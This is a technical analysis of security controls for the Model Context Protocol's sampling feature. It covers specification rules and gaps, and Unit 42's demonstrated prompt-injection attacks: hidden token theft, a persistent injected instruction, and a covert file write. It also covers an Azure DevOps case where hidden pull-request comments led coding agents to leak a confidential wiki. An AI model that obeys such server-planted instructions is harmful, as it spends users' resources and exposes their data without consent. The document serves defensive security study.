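# Security controls when tools ask a language model to generate content

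## How a tool server asks a client's model for text

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. In most MCP traffic, the application's language model picks a tool, and the application calls the program that provides it. Sampling, one of the protocol's features, lets requests go the other way. The program sends a prompt to the application, which runs its language model on the prompt and returns the text.

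An outside party thus writes instructions for a model that someone else pays for. Security controls on sampling determine which of those prompts reach the model and what happens to the answers. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the revision of 28 July 2026, but it still works, and they announced that it will keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Host, client, server and model

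The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that handles only that connection. The server is an external program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. The host can reach the language model directly, but under MCP the server cannot.

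Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling which connections exist, enforcing consent and coordinating all use of the model. One of its design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The server receives the context it needs for its task, and the full history stays with the host.

An ordinary tool call fits this division, because the server supplies a tool description and some data, while the host decides when the model runs and puts together the prompt. The overview on the Model Context Protocol site uses a weather tool as an example. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the host merges the lists from all its servers into one for the model. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks the weather tool and fills in the arguments, here a city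 and a system of units. The client sends these to the server in a tools/call message. The server looks up the weather and returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to use.

The server writes the prompt in a sampling request, which has the message type sampling/createMessage. The text the model returns is called a completion. The client guide on the Model Context Protocol site describes these requests as separate model calls, so the model does not automatically receive the conversation that led to them.

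### A file summary from start to finish

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, illustrated sampling with a tool named summarize_file. With sampling, the server reads the file and then, instead of running its own summarising algorithm, has the user's model write the summary.

The host's first chance to refuse sampling comes before any file is open, because a client has to declare that it supports the feature and the host can leave that declaration out.

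Suppose the client has declared that it supports sampling, and the user asks for a summary of a quarterly report. The model picks the summarize_file tool, the host asks the user for permission, and the client sends tools/call with the file's name. So far the server has seen only that name, and the user, or whoever holds the host's account with the model provider, has paid for one ordinary model turn.

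Next the server reads the file. Neither the user nor the host sees what the server does with the contents. The host can tell a server which folders to stay within, but the Model Context Protocol guide treats those limits as advisory and leaves enforcement to the operating system.

The server then composes the sampling request. Up to the November 2025 revision, it sends the request as a separate message while the tool call is still open. In the July 2026 revision, it responds to the tool call by listing the input it needs, and the client repeats the call with that input attached. This pattern is called a multi round-trip request. The main fields are the same in both cases. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) and the schema on the Model Context Protocol site define them as follows.

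| Field | What the server puts in it | What the client may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| messages | The prompt: a list of messages, each with the role "user" or "assistant" | Show it to the user, who can edit or refuse it |
| systemPrompt | An optional standing instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant" | Change or drop it without telling the server |
| modelPreferences | Weights from 0 to 1 for cost, speed and intelligence, plus names of preferred models | Ignore them and pick another model |
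| includeContext | "none" (the default), "thisServer" or "allServers" | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| maxTokens | The largest number of tokens (word fragments) that the model may generate | Generate fewer, never more |

For the quarterly report, the messages field would hold a request for a three-point summary, followed by the text of the report. In the specification's examples, the server's text has the role "user", which is also the usual role for what a person types, so the role does not show whether a server or a person wrote the prompt.

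The schema requires the maxTokens field and describes it as a way to prevent runaway completions. Because the server chooses the number, the field does little to stop a server from requesting more text than it needs. A client that wants a tighter limit has to apply its own.

The includeContext field can expose data from outside the task. With "allServers", the server requests context from every server the host is connected to, so a file server could receive a completion that draws on the user's database. Model Context Protocol gives this risk as a reason a client might withhold information. The maintainers have deprecated both values of the field other than "none".

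The request now reaches the host, which can show it to the user for review. The specification recommends this review but does not require it, and hosts may offer automatic approval for operations the user trusts. During a review, the user sees the prompt, including the report's text, and can edit, approve or refuse it. A refusal at this point uses no tokens. In the November 2025 edition of Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the client then returns error code −1, but in the 2026 edition it need not reply.

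If the user approves, the client chooses a model and runs it. The model receives the report, and if it runs outside the user's machine, so does the company that operates it. The tokens use API credits or part of a usage quota on the host's side of the connection, not the server's, even though the server supplied the prompt.

The host receives the completion along with the model's name and the reason generation stopped. A second review, also a recommendation, lets the user read the completion, edit it, and decide whether the server sees it. The model has already used the tokens, so refusing at this point protects only the data.

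After receiving the completion, the server finishes the tool call. In Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a guide for programmers, the server usually returns the model's response as the tool's output. The host adds that output to the user's conversation, so the model receives the summary again, this time as a tool result among the user's own messages. Nothing in the exchange requires the server to return the text that the user approved. The server can shorten, add to or replace the summary, and the user pays for the model turn that processes the output.

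A summary needs a single completion, but since November 2025 a sampling request can also offer the model tools. These tools apply only to that request and need not match the tools the server lists publicly. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the server asks for the weather in Paris and London and offers a tool named get_weather. The model responds with two tool calls, the client passes them back, and the server runs them. The server then sends a new sampling request with the earlier messages and the two results. A series of such requests is called a tool loop. The example's diagram shows four user reviews, one before and one after each of the two model calls. At that rate, a loop of ten model calls would involve twenty user reviews. Each request also repeats the history, so the prompts to read and pay for get longer as the loop continues.

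### Why the designers wanted it

The main reason for sampling is that it lets servers use AI capabilities without API keys of their own, a benefit that Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) described from the start. An API key is the credential a model provider uses to identify an account and bill it. Without sampling, the developer of a summarising server has to open an account and pay for every user's summaries, or ask each user for a key. The developer also has to write code for a particular provider's interface. With sampling, the server needs neither the account nor that code, and it works with whatever model the host has.

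The client chooses the model. A server can suggest Anthropic's Sonnet models with the hint "claude-3-sonnet", and in the specification's example, a client that has access only to Google's models maps that hint to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that has approved one provider for its data can therefore connect an outside server without letting that server's developer pick the model.

Using a separate model call also leaves more room in the main conversation's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The Model Context Protocol guide describes a travel server whose findBestFlight tool collects 47 flights from airlines and sends them to the user's model in a separate call, to be weighed against the user's preferences for a morning departure and at most one layover. The tool then presents three recommendations, so the main conversation doesn't have to hold the full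 list.

These conveniences come with a bad incentive, because the tool server writes the prompt and another party pays for it. That party may never see the prompt unless the host displays it.

### MCP and other agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main example of such requests because it defines them explicitly and many developers build on it. At the July 2026 release, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. That figure overstates the exposure, probably by a lot, because download counts usually include automated installations and don't show how many hosts support sampling, which Unit 42 called an underused feature.

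Agent2Agent (A2A), by contrast, is an open standard for communication between independent AI agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* lists as one aim that agents can work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the other agent's model and plan also stay hidden. The foundation lists four objects in the protocol: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is what the task produced. None of these is a request for the other side to run its model on a given prompt.

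Lossless Group's profile of A2A lists eight task states. The closest to sampling is "input required", which pauses the task until the user supplies more information, so A2A appears to have no direct equivalent. An application could still let its own model write the missing input. It would then take on some of the same risks as sampling, since the remote agent's question would in effect be a prompt.

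### The threat model

In its analysis of sampling, Unit 42 assumed that the host, the client and the model work correctly and that the server is untrusted. The server may be malicious from the start, or attackers may compromise it later, for instance through its supply chain (the outside code and updates it depends on). The analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptography, attacks on the client's infrastructure, tricks that get users to install a malicious server, and implementation flaws such as buffer overflows. The same assumptions apply below. Real hosts can have faults, but these assumptions isolate what a server can do through sampling alone.

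Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It can succeed even when the model works as intended, because the model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In an ordinary tool call, a hostile server has to hide its instruction in the tool's description or result. When a server requests text through sampling, it can write the whole prompt, including the system prompt. Unit 42 pointed out that the server also controls how it processes the answer.

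Suppose the summarising server adds a line to its request telling the model to end the summary by recommending some other program. The rest of the prompt is what the user wanted. Both parts come from the same server, in the same message and under the same role, so a filter cannot separate them by origin. It has to use their meaning, or compare the prompt with the user's task. A server that isn't malicious can also pass on an injection if the file it reads contains one. The host cannot easily distinguish the two cases, and has the same reason to distrust the request in both.

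### The five safeguards

Five kinds of control bear on these requests, and they act at different points along the path of the summary request.

- User approval is a step at which a person can inspect, change or refuse a sampling request or its completion. It catches a prompt that looks wrong to a reader, provided that the person reads it.
- Content validation means checking or transforming the prompt before the model receives it, and the completion before anything acts on it. Unit 42 suggested, among other measures, strict templates that keep the user's content apart from the server's changes, and a filter that removes instruction-like phrases from completions.
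- A scope restriction limits which servers may make requests, and which context, tools and models a request may reach. A host might accept prompts from the summariser but attach nothing from other servers.
- A usage limit caps the number, size or cost of requests over a period. It can stop a server whose requests look harmless one at a time and run into the thousands.
- An audit log records who requested what, what the user approved, what ran and what came back. A log stops nothing by itself, but without one a user who finds an odd charge at the end of the month has little to go on in working out which server caused it.

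## What the protocol text requires and leaves open

The MCP specification covers four of these five safeguards for sampling, mostly as recommendations, and leaves out the audit log. It applies to every host, so it sets the minimum that a user can count on in any product. The revision of 25 November 2025 is the most useful to read closely because it was the last before the maintainers deprecated sampling and the first to allow tools inside a sampling request.

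### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview page of the November 2025 revision, uses capitalised keywords to show how binding each rule is. It takes their definitions from BCP 14, an Internet Engineering Task Force convention. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option. The words have these meanings only when they are in capitals.

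The overview page uses lower-case "must" and "should" for user approval. It states that "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests" and that users should control whether sampling happens at all, which prompt the model receives and which results the server can see. In the same passage, the maintainers concede that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. They then add, with the keyword capitalised, that implementers SHOULD build robust consent and authorization flows.

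According to the sampling page of Model Context Protocol, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny requests. Both reviews in the file-summary example, before and after the model runs, also carry a SHOULD. The comments in the protocol's schema, the formal definition of its messages, are worded differently. In *v2025_11_25*, a version of the schema for Python programmers, the client "should inform the user", in lower case, before it returns a completion. The overview page words consent more strongly than the sampling page, but the requirement has only the force of a SHOULD.

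The wordings also differ in meaning. Explicit approval means that a person says yes to a request. The ability to deny a request could be a stop button that appears while the model is already running, or perhaps a setting that turns sampling off.

### The security list

The sampling page ends with a list of seven security items. Five apply to every sampling request, and four of those are recommendations.

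Under the protocol, clients SHOULD implement user approval controls, but the text doesn't specify whether one approval covers a single request, a whole session or everything a server will ever send. Approval also creates an engineering problem that a host can avoid by skipping the review. The original tool call stays open while the user reads the request. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a later change to the protocol, warns that this delay may have no upper limit and that network equipment with short timeouts may cut the connection before the user answers.

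Clients and servers SHOULD both validate the content of sampling messages. Validation could mean checking that a message is well formed or searching it for hidden instructions, and the protocol doesn't specify which. The rules for ordinary tool calls are more concrete. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), servers MUST validate all tool inputs and sanitize outputs. A tool can also publish an output schema, which lists the fields and types of its results, and clients SHOULD check the results against it. Sampling messages contain free text, images or audio and have no comparable schema. A host that scans only the text would miss an instruction written inside an image. Because the host has to treat the server as untrusted, only the client's validation protects the user.

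Clients SHOULD respect model preference hints, a recommendation that benefits the server more than the user. A server that gives intelligence a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0 is requesting a strong model that someone else pays for. The same page makes the hints advisory, so a host can still use a cheaper model.

Clients SHOULD implement rate limiting, but the page gives no number or period and doesn't specify whether to count requests or tokens. The text is stricter about ordinary tool calls, where servers MUST limit the rate of invocations. A server is therefore required to protect itself from a busy client, while protecting a user's account from a busy server is only recommended. The stricter rule gives no number either, so the difference may be small in practice.

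The fifth item, the only general one with a MUST, requires both parties to handle sensitive data appropriately. The page defines neither "sensitive" nor "appropriately", so a tester has nothing to check. The same revision handles this better in its rules for elicitation, a feature that lets a server request information from the user. Model Context Protocol's page on elicitation defines sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, and servers MUST NOT request it through a form. A tester can check a form against that rule. The sampling page has no equivalent ban on prompts that try to extract a password from the model's context.

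The last two items concern tool loops. Servers MUST return matching results for the model's tool calls, and both parties SHOULD limit the number of iterations.

The November 2024 edition of Model Context Protocol's sampling page has the same five general security items, word for word, and the same warning about a human in the loop. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also keeps that warning unchanged. The security list gained only two items in a year, both made necessary by tool use. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists nine major changes for the November 2025 revision. Three concern authorization, and the only one about sampling adds tools.

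These rules permit a client that declares support for sampling, runs every prompt and returns every completion without anyone reviewing them, and sets no limits. Such a client departs from several recommendations, but its developer can claim a good reason and doesn't have to publish it. Only one general MUST might prohibit this client, and whether it does depends on the meaning of "appropriately".

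### Capabilities and context

The text is firmer on scope because the protocol controls it through capabilities. Clients that support sampling MUST declare the sampling capability. Since November 2025, they can also declare sampling.tools, for requests that offer the model tools, and sampling.context, for requests that use the includeContext field. A host declares capabilities separately to each server, so it could declare sampling to a summariser it trusts but not to a newly installed server.

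The rule for `sampling.tools` is stricter than the rule for `sampling.context`. Servers MUST NOT send tools to a client that hasn't declared `sampling.tools`, but they only SHOULD NOT request context from a client that hasn't declared `sampling.context`. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), the proposal that introduced both flags, requires clients to return an error if a server sends tools when the client hasn't declared that capability. A similar requirement for context is struck out in the proposal. The weaker rule therefore applies to the field that can be used to request other servers' data, though clients can ignore requests for context, as the schema comments published by Model Context Protocol allow.

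The text doesn't define what counts as context for the includeContext values "thisServer" and "allServers". It could be documents the servers offer, the results of earlier tool calls or part of the conversation. Chafik described context inclusion as "ambiguously defined" and suggested that the two values might have been meant to let the model call those servers' tools. The ambiguity matters to a user deciding whether to approve a request, because attaching a document is very different from allowing a search of their mailbox.

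Chafik also thought the ambiguity and the other precautions sampling needs might be part of the reason few clients had adopted it. His proposal discouraged both values without removing them. They are now due for removal no later than sampling itself, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

The capability flags are on or off, and none of them limits a server to particular models, purposes or amounts of use. The schema lets clients define their own capabilities, but the client would still have to enforce any such limit itself, because a server that doesn't recognise the capability won't follow it and a hostile server has no reason to.

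The November 2025 revision also added experimental support for tasks, which separate a request from its result. If the client has declared support for it, a server can request a completion as a task. The client returns a receipt at once, and the server collects the completion later. The schema allows the result to remain available indefinitely. A host may therefore handle the request, approval and delivery at different times, and sensitive text may remain in storage in between.

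The sampling page describes requests as nested inside other operations, such as a tool call, but the binding text didn't require this, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal on associated requests. Over HTTP, a server could also send requests on a separate stream, where messages SHOULD be unrelated to anything the client was currently requesting. A user could therefore see an approval prompt without having done anything to cause it.

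A scan of the code-sharing site GitHub, reported in the proposal, found only one project that sent such unprompted requests, and it belonged to the proposal's author. This is somewhat reassuring, but public code is a poor guide to what attackers write. The maintainers later made the link to a client request mandatory.

### Tools inside a sampling request

Before November 2025, a server that let the model use tools during sampling had to describe them in its prompt and work out from the returned text which tool the model was calling. Chafik's proposal, SEP-1577, added dedicated fields for tools and tool calls. Each tool in a request has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The server can also set a field called toolChoice to "auto" (the model decides, which is the default), "required" (the model has to call at least one tool) or "none". Each tool call in the completion has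 an identifier, a name and arguments. As in the weather example, the server then runs the tools and sends the results in a new request, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or one side stops.

The host assembles the list of tools for an ordinary tool call, but in a sampling loop the server supplies the list and runs the code. A user who approves a call to get_weather approves sending the arguments to the server. The host cannot check whether the server looked up the weather, did something else as well, or invented the result.

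The added risk is limited because a server can already run any code on its own machine, and a tool loop gives it no access to the host's tools. The loop does give the server arguments written by the user's model, which may contain private data, and further model calls on the user's account. Chafik acknowledges these extra calls in the summary, writing that servers run their own loops "using the client's tokens (still under the user supervision)".

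A server can use a tool call just to get an answer in a fixed format, without ever running a tool. It offers a single tool and sets toolChoice to "required", so the model has to put its answer into the tool's arguments, in the shape that the schema prescribes. According to Chafik, structured answers of this kind are a major use of sampling. A review screen that displays "the model wants to run save_record" may therefore describe an action that will never happen.

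The protocol doesn't forbid a host from adding its own tools during a sampling request. Chafik considered letting the client call other servers' tools, with the user choosing which ones. He noted that this might need no change to the specification because clients are already free to do it, but he also saw a high potential for privacy leaks. A user who enables a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails through the completion. The limited scope of tool loops therefore depends partly on how hosts are built.

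After a message with tool calls, the next message MUST contain only tool results, one for each call, with matching identifiers. If the model requests the weather in Paris and London, a reply with only the Paris result is invalid, and so is one that adds a sentence of ordinary text. Clients SHOULD return error code −32602 in either case.

The sampling page repeats these rules in its security list, but says they are there for compatibility with the model providers' interfaces. Chafik traced the requirement that every tool call be answered to the interface of Anthropic's Claude models. The rules offer little protection against a hostile server, which can place an instruction inside a tool result instead of next to it. The server also sends back the whole history in each round, including the messages attributed to the model. The sampling page has no specific rule that the client compare those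 messages with what its model produced.

The protocol recommends a limit on iterations but gives no number, and clients will find the limit hard to apply because each round arrives as a separate request and no field identifies the loop or counts its rounds. A client can recognise a continuing loop from the repeated history, but not if the server shortens or rewrites it, so counting all requests from a server is more reliable.

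The page suggests that a server limit its own tool-calling loop by setting toolChoice to "none" in the last round, which forbids further tool calls. Chafik noted that Anthropic's interface might still return a tool call under that setting, while OpenAI's would not, so a client may have to enforce the ban itself.

### Gaps by safeguard

| Safeguard | Rule for sampling in November 2025 | How binding | What is missing |
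|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | A person can deny requests, view and edit prompts, and see completions before delivery | SHOULD | A duty to show which server is asking; how many requests one approval may cover |
| Content validation | Both parties validate messages; tool results match tool calls | SHOULD for validation, MUST for matching | A definition of validation; origin marking; a check of the returned history |
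| Scope restriction | The client declares sampling, tools and context, and can ignore requests for context | MUST for declaring sampling and tools; SHOULD NOT for undeclared context; MAY for ignoring it | A definition of context; limits by model or purpose; authorization for use of the model |
| Usage limit | Clients limit rates; both parties limit tool loops; each request states maxTokens | SHOULD for the limits; maxTokens is a required field | Numbers; a cumulative budget; a token count in the result; an error code for a rate limit |
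| Audit log | None in the security list | Not applicable | A duty to log; which details to record; how long to keep them |

The message format lacks a token budget that applies across requests. The request parameters that Model Context Protocol lists for Kotlin programmers include maxTokens, temperature (a setting for randomness), stop sequences and tools, but no limit on total tokens per session or day. A thousand requests for 1,000 tokens each could produce a million tokens of output without any request exceeding its own limit.

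Model Context Protocol's *CreateMessageResult* has no dedicated field for a token count either. It lists the role, the content, the model's name, the reason generation stopped and a field for free-form metadata. This matters less than the missing budget, since a host can usually get usage figures from its model provider and keep its own total. The server, however, doesn't receive a count of the tokens its prompt used, so a server developer who wants to stay within a budget has to estimate.

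A client that imposes a rate limit has no standard way to report it. The sampling page defines code −1 for a request that the user rejected and −32602 for faulty tool results. The codes that Model Context Protocol lists from earlier revisions cover a missing resource and a required elicitation. The client can return −1, which falsely reports that the user refused, or invent a code that the server may not recognize. Either way, a well-behaved server has no reliable basis for choosing between retrying later and giving up. The missing code mainly affects reliability, because a hostile server would ignore the difference between a rate limit and a refusal.

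A more serious omission is that the sampling page doesn't require the client to tell the user or the model which connection a request came through, although the client knows this. The message roles don't reveal it either. The protocol's content annotations can record the intended audience, a priority and the time of the last change, but not the source.

Even a correct server name does not prove who wrote a prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes an attack in which someone obtains another user's session identifier and uses it to place a malicious message in a queue that several servers share. The legitimate server then delivers the message to the client. Servers MUST use hard-to-guess session identifiers and MUST NOT use sessions for authentication, but the client depends on them to comply.

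According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, but the security list for sampling has no such item. A log of tool calls would show that summarize_file ran, but not necessarily that the server sent six prompts to the user's model during that run, or what they contained. MCP's logging feature lets a client adjust the log messages it receives from a server, so it can hardly replace a record of what the server itself did.

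Authorization in MCP determines what a client may do on a server, using OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens. In a sampling request, the server uses the client's model, and the protocol text provides no token or set of permissions for that. The declared capability alone gives the server the right to ask. A company could therefore control which employees may reach a document server and still have no protocol-level way to limit that server to using the company's model for summaries.

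### The case for leaving the rules to hosts

The maintainers kept the rules loose partly because hosts differ. A code editor has a screen and an attentive user, while a program that sorts support tickets overnight has neither. A binding rule that a person approve each request would exclude the overnight program or push its developer to automate the approval. No single rate limit would suit both. The sampling page therefore leaves implementations free to choose any interface. The maintainers are right that a protocol cannot enforce an interface, because a server that receives a completion cannot tell whether anybody read it.

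The rules for elicitation weaken this argument. Model Context Protocol's elicitation page also states that the protocol mandates no particular interaction model, yet it sets binding rules for what users see. Clients MUST make clear which server is requesting information and MUST offer ways to decline and cancel. If a server requests that the user visit a web address, the client MUST show the full address and MUST NOT open it without explicit consent. The maintainers cannot enforce these rules either, but customers and security reviewers can test whether a client follows them.

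The Model Context Protocol's security guidance on authorization in the same revision is even more detailed. Some MCP servers act as proxies, passing requests on to another company's service. The consent page of such a proxy MUST name the requesting client and display the permissions it wants. The proxy MUST also keep a register of the clients each user has approved. If it uses browser cookies to remember consent, their names must start with a specified prefix. A similar rule could have required a register of servers approved for sampling.

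The difference may exist because the maintainers judged sampling less dangerous. Opening a malicious web address or misdirecting an access token can immediately give an attacker control of an account, while a bad completion is often just bad text. That judgment was easier to defend in 2024, when a request produced a single message, than after the maintainers added tool loops.

Several gaps have nothing to do with interfaces. An error code, a budget field and an origin label are parts of a message format, which a protocol exists to define. Chafik's remark about low adoption suggests that vagueness also puts developers off, although he named the other precautions around sampling as a possible cause too. Stricter duties might have put off even more developers.

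Because hosts vary, the protocol has good reason not to mandate a fixed approval screen or a universal rate limit. It could still reasonably require every client to keep a log and enforce a cap of its own choosing, since neither needs a screen. A program that runs overnight, with nobody there to refuse a request, needs the log and the cap more than a code editor does.

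## Attacks demonstrated on a working client

The protocol leaves most of the protection to hosts, so the practical risk depends on how products handle a server's prompts. Unit 42 tested a widely used coding assistant with a malicious server. The server used sampling to generate text at the user's expense, to change how the assistant answered a later question, and to have a file written that the user had not requested. Only the first of these attacks clearly depended on sampling.

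The study was public by 6 December 2025, when OffSeq's database of security threats listed it as *New Prompt Injection Attack Vectors Through MCP Sampling*, eleven days after the November revision added tools to sampling requests. Unit 42 describes the messages and system prompt in a sampling request but doesn't mention a field for tools, so the tested client probably followed an earlier revision.

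### The test server

Unit 42 built its server from "everything", a demonstration server from Anthropic that uses all of MCP's features. The team added a tool named code_summarizer, which takes code and sends the user's model a preset prompt for a summary. The tool worked as described, so nothing about its function would make the assistant avoid it.

The host was a code editor that supports sampling. Unit 42 withheld the vendor's name because other assistants with sampling could have the same weakness. In the tests, a user asked the assistant to summarise the open file, which was the main source file of the "everything" server. The assistant picked the code_summarizer tool, and the tool's server added its own instruction to the summary prompt.

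Unit 42 describes client review as a normal step in sampling, but doesn't report whether this editor showed the user the server's prompt. The tests therefore show what happens once a hostile request gets through, but not how often a review screen would have stopped it.

### Extra text at the user's expense

In the resource theft test, the server ended its prompt with an instruction to write a short story after the summary. The model's completion contained both. The user saw an ordinary summary in the chat window. The story appeared only in the server's raw console output, which the user could open but had little reason to.

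Unit 42 put the extra output at about 1,000 words, billed to the user's API credits. That is roughly 1,300 tokens, which would cost a little over a cent at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens. The theft becomes worthwhile when a server repeats it on every call and, instead of a story, requests work its operator needs, such as translating documents for customers.

The server inserted its text through the messages field. A user who reviewed the prompt could have caught the added line, but probably only by reading to the end of a message that also contained a source file. Reviewing the completion would also have revealed the story, but only after the tokens had been used. A usage limit would hardly have affected one story, since 1,000 words is a normal length for an answer, but it could have stopped the server from repeating the request hundreds of times.

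The server returned the whole completion, including the story, as the tool's output. The editor then condensed that output into a brief summary for the chat window, which left out the story and so hid the evidence of the attack. Unit 42 stressed that summarizing the output was a design choice of the tested client. Other hosts might show the full response or warn about hidden content, so the team did not claim that the attack would go unnoticed everywhere.

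This caveat may overstate how much other clients differ. In most assistants, the model reads a tool's result and writes an answer based on it, and a model asked for a code summary would probably leave out an unrelated story. A more carefully designed server would also withhold the story and return only the summary, so even a host that displayed every tool result in full would show nothing unusual. The client would have a record of the story only if it saved a copy of the completion before sending it to the server.

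### An instruction that persisted

In the conversation hijacking test, the server prompted the model to include in its answer a rule about how the assistant should speak from then on. The model did so, and the rule became part of the user's conversation. When the user then asked for improvements to the code and told the assistant not to use any tools, the assistant listed eight suggestions in pirate speech.

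The assistant was told to answer without tools, so the server could not send its instruction again, and the effect came from text already in the conversation. Unit 42 concluded that such an instruction affects all later turns, but its published example is a single follow-up question, which doesn't show how long the effect would last in a session of several hours.

Pirate speech is a clear signal for a test because a user would notice it at once. A real attacker would choose a less noticeable instruction, such as a rule to recommend a particular software package or to leave out security warnings. Even in the test, the user would probably have had to open the tool's raw output to find out why the assistant was talking like a pirate.

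A usage limit would not have helped here, because the rule is only a sentence or two long. A person or a filter could have caught it in the server's prompt or in the completion. The server could still add the rule to the tool result afterwards, so the host also has to check that result as it enters the conversation.

### A file write the user did not request

In the covert tool invocation test, the malicious server added an instruction telling the model to write the summary and also call writeFile, a tool the server itself supplied. The assistant saved the complete response to a local file. The summary mentioned the file in its running text, where Unit 42 expected users to overlook it. The published text names the file tmp.txt, but a screenshot shows everything_summary.log, possibly because the screenshots come from different runs.

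Unit 42 doesn't specify which model call invoked writeFile. The editor may have made its tools available to the model during the sampling request. Or the completion may have contained a written command, which the server returned as a tool result and the assistant's main model then followed. The screenshots fit the second explanation better, because one shows the command in the model's text and the next caption describes the assistant following it.

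A host can block the direct path by withholding its own tools from sampling requests. This does not stop a command that arrives in a tool result, so the host also has to check the result or ask the user before writing the file.

Requiring approval for each tool call would cover both paths. Unit 42 says that in normal MCP use the client asks for permission before it runs a tool, yet the file write happened without explicit consent. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the editor had no approval prompt for this tool or the testers had turned on automatic approval.

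The attack as demonstrated gave the server little new ability, because a server that runs on the user's computer can usually write files without a model. Unit 42 noted that another server, such as the commonly used filesystem server, could supply writeFile instead. The attack would then be more serious, especially if the malicious server ran on a remote machine and had no other way to reach the user's disk.

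### Whether the attacks needed sampling

Unit 42 did not test whether a hostile server could carry out the same attacks without sampling. That test would have required switching sampling off and having the same server put the same instructions into an ordinary tool result. Other research fills much of this gap and suggests that neither the persistent instruction nor the file write needed sampling.

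*MCPGuard* (2025) warns that instructions in an ordinary tool result can be enough to steer a model. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a case much like the file write. A legitimate weather tool returns output with a malicious payload, and a separate, also legitimate, file-writing tool saves it to disk. Invariant Labs showed a similar chain with GitHub, in which text in a public issue led an agent to fetch data from a private repository and publish it in a pull request (a proposed code change).

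An attack can also work through a legitimate server. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security described a flaw in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), an attacker could hide a comment in a pull request's description. The website did not display the comment, but the server passed it word for word to the reviewer's agent. In Manifold's test, the agent then started an automated job in another project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker could not open, and posted the page's contents where the attacker could read them.

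Manifold reproduced this chain with two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Both ran with automatic approval, so the tool calls went ahead without an approval prompt. Microsoft had already added a defence to some of the server's other tools that wrapped outside text in markers identifying it to the model as data, but the tool that returned pull requests didn't use it. None of these steps involved sampling.

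A server can also insert a lasting instruction into a conversation in simpler ways. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a client adds a server's tool descriptions to the model's context as soon as it connects to the server, so the server can influence the model before anyone calls its tools. Servers can also offer ready-made prompts for users to pick, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) warns that a malicious server can append instructions to them.

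The server used sampling to have the model write the pirate rule and then returned the rule as its own output, although the server could have written it directly. Using sampling this way might help an attacker if a host trusts text from its own model more than text from a server, but Unit 42 did not test this.

| What the server wants | Through ordinary tools | Through sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Work from the user's model | Persuade the main model to write the text and hand it over in a tool call | Request it and receive the completion |
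| A lasting instruction in the conversation | Put it in a tool description or result | Have the model write it, then return it as a tool result |
| A call to another server's tool | Put the instruction in a tool result | The same, or a direct call if the host makes that tool available during the request |
| A system prompt of its own | Not available | Available for the separate model call, unless the client changes it |

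An ordinary malicious tool can also waste a user's quota by returning a very long result that the model has to read. But an attacker who wants something useful from the model has to persuade it to write the text and pass it to the server in another tool call. Both steps take place in the user's conversation, where the model can see the user's real request and may refuse.

With sampling, the client returns the completion to the server by design. Unit 42's server could have requested the story separately instead of hiding it behind a code summary, and the model would have had no user task to compare the request with. Such a request needs no prompt injection, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would probably pass it because its wording isn't hostile. The host has to decide whether the server's function calls for a story and how many requests to allow.

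### How far the results carry

Unit 42 reported three successful demonstrations on one product. It did not name the model or say how many attempts it made, so the study shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Later experiments address the success rate. Unit 42 also did not name the vendor, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same editor or check whether the vendor has since changed it.

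Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them in the article, so it has an interest in presenting sampling as dangerous. This interest is more of a reason to question the company's rating of all three attacks as "critical" than to doubt that they took place, since each one follows from how clients normally work. The rating is especially questionable for the two attacks that ordinary tools also make possible.

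Later coverage adds little independent support. Blueinfy's *Model Context Protocol Sampling Attack* recounts Unit 42's findings and reports no new tests. The OffSeq entry rates the threat as medium, but software generated that analysis from a link to the original article.

### Vulnerability records and incidents

Public records contain no confirmed case of an attacker using sampling against real users. OffSeq's entry from December 2025 lists no known exploits. The longer lists of MCP flaws don't feature sampling either.

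The broadest of these lists is in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026). The researchers searched the CVE database, the standard public register of software flaws, and found 119 records that mentioned MCP between January 2025 and February 2026. Many used the abbreviation for something else, such as chip packaging. After removing these and other unsuitable entries, they kept 24 vulnerabilities. Sixteen involved command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) or remote code execution. They traced three of the 24 to gaps in the protocol itself, which concerned network connections and the handling of addresses. None of the paper's categories covers sampling.

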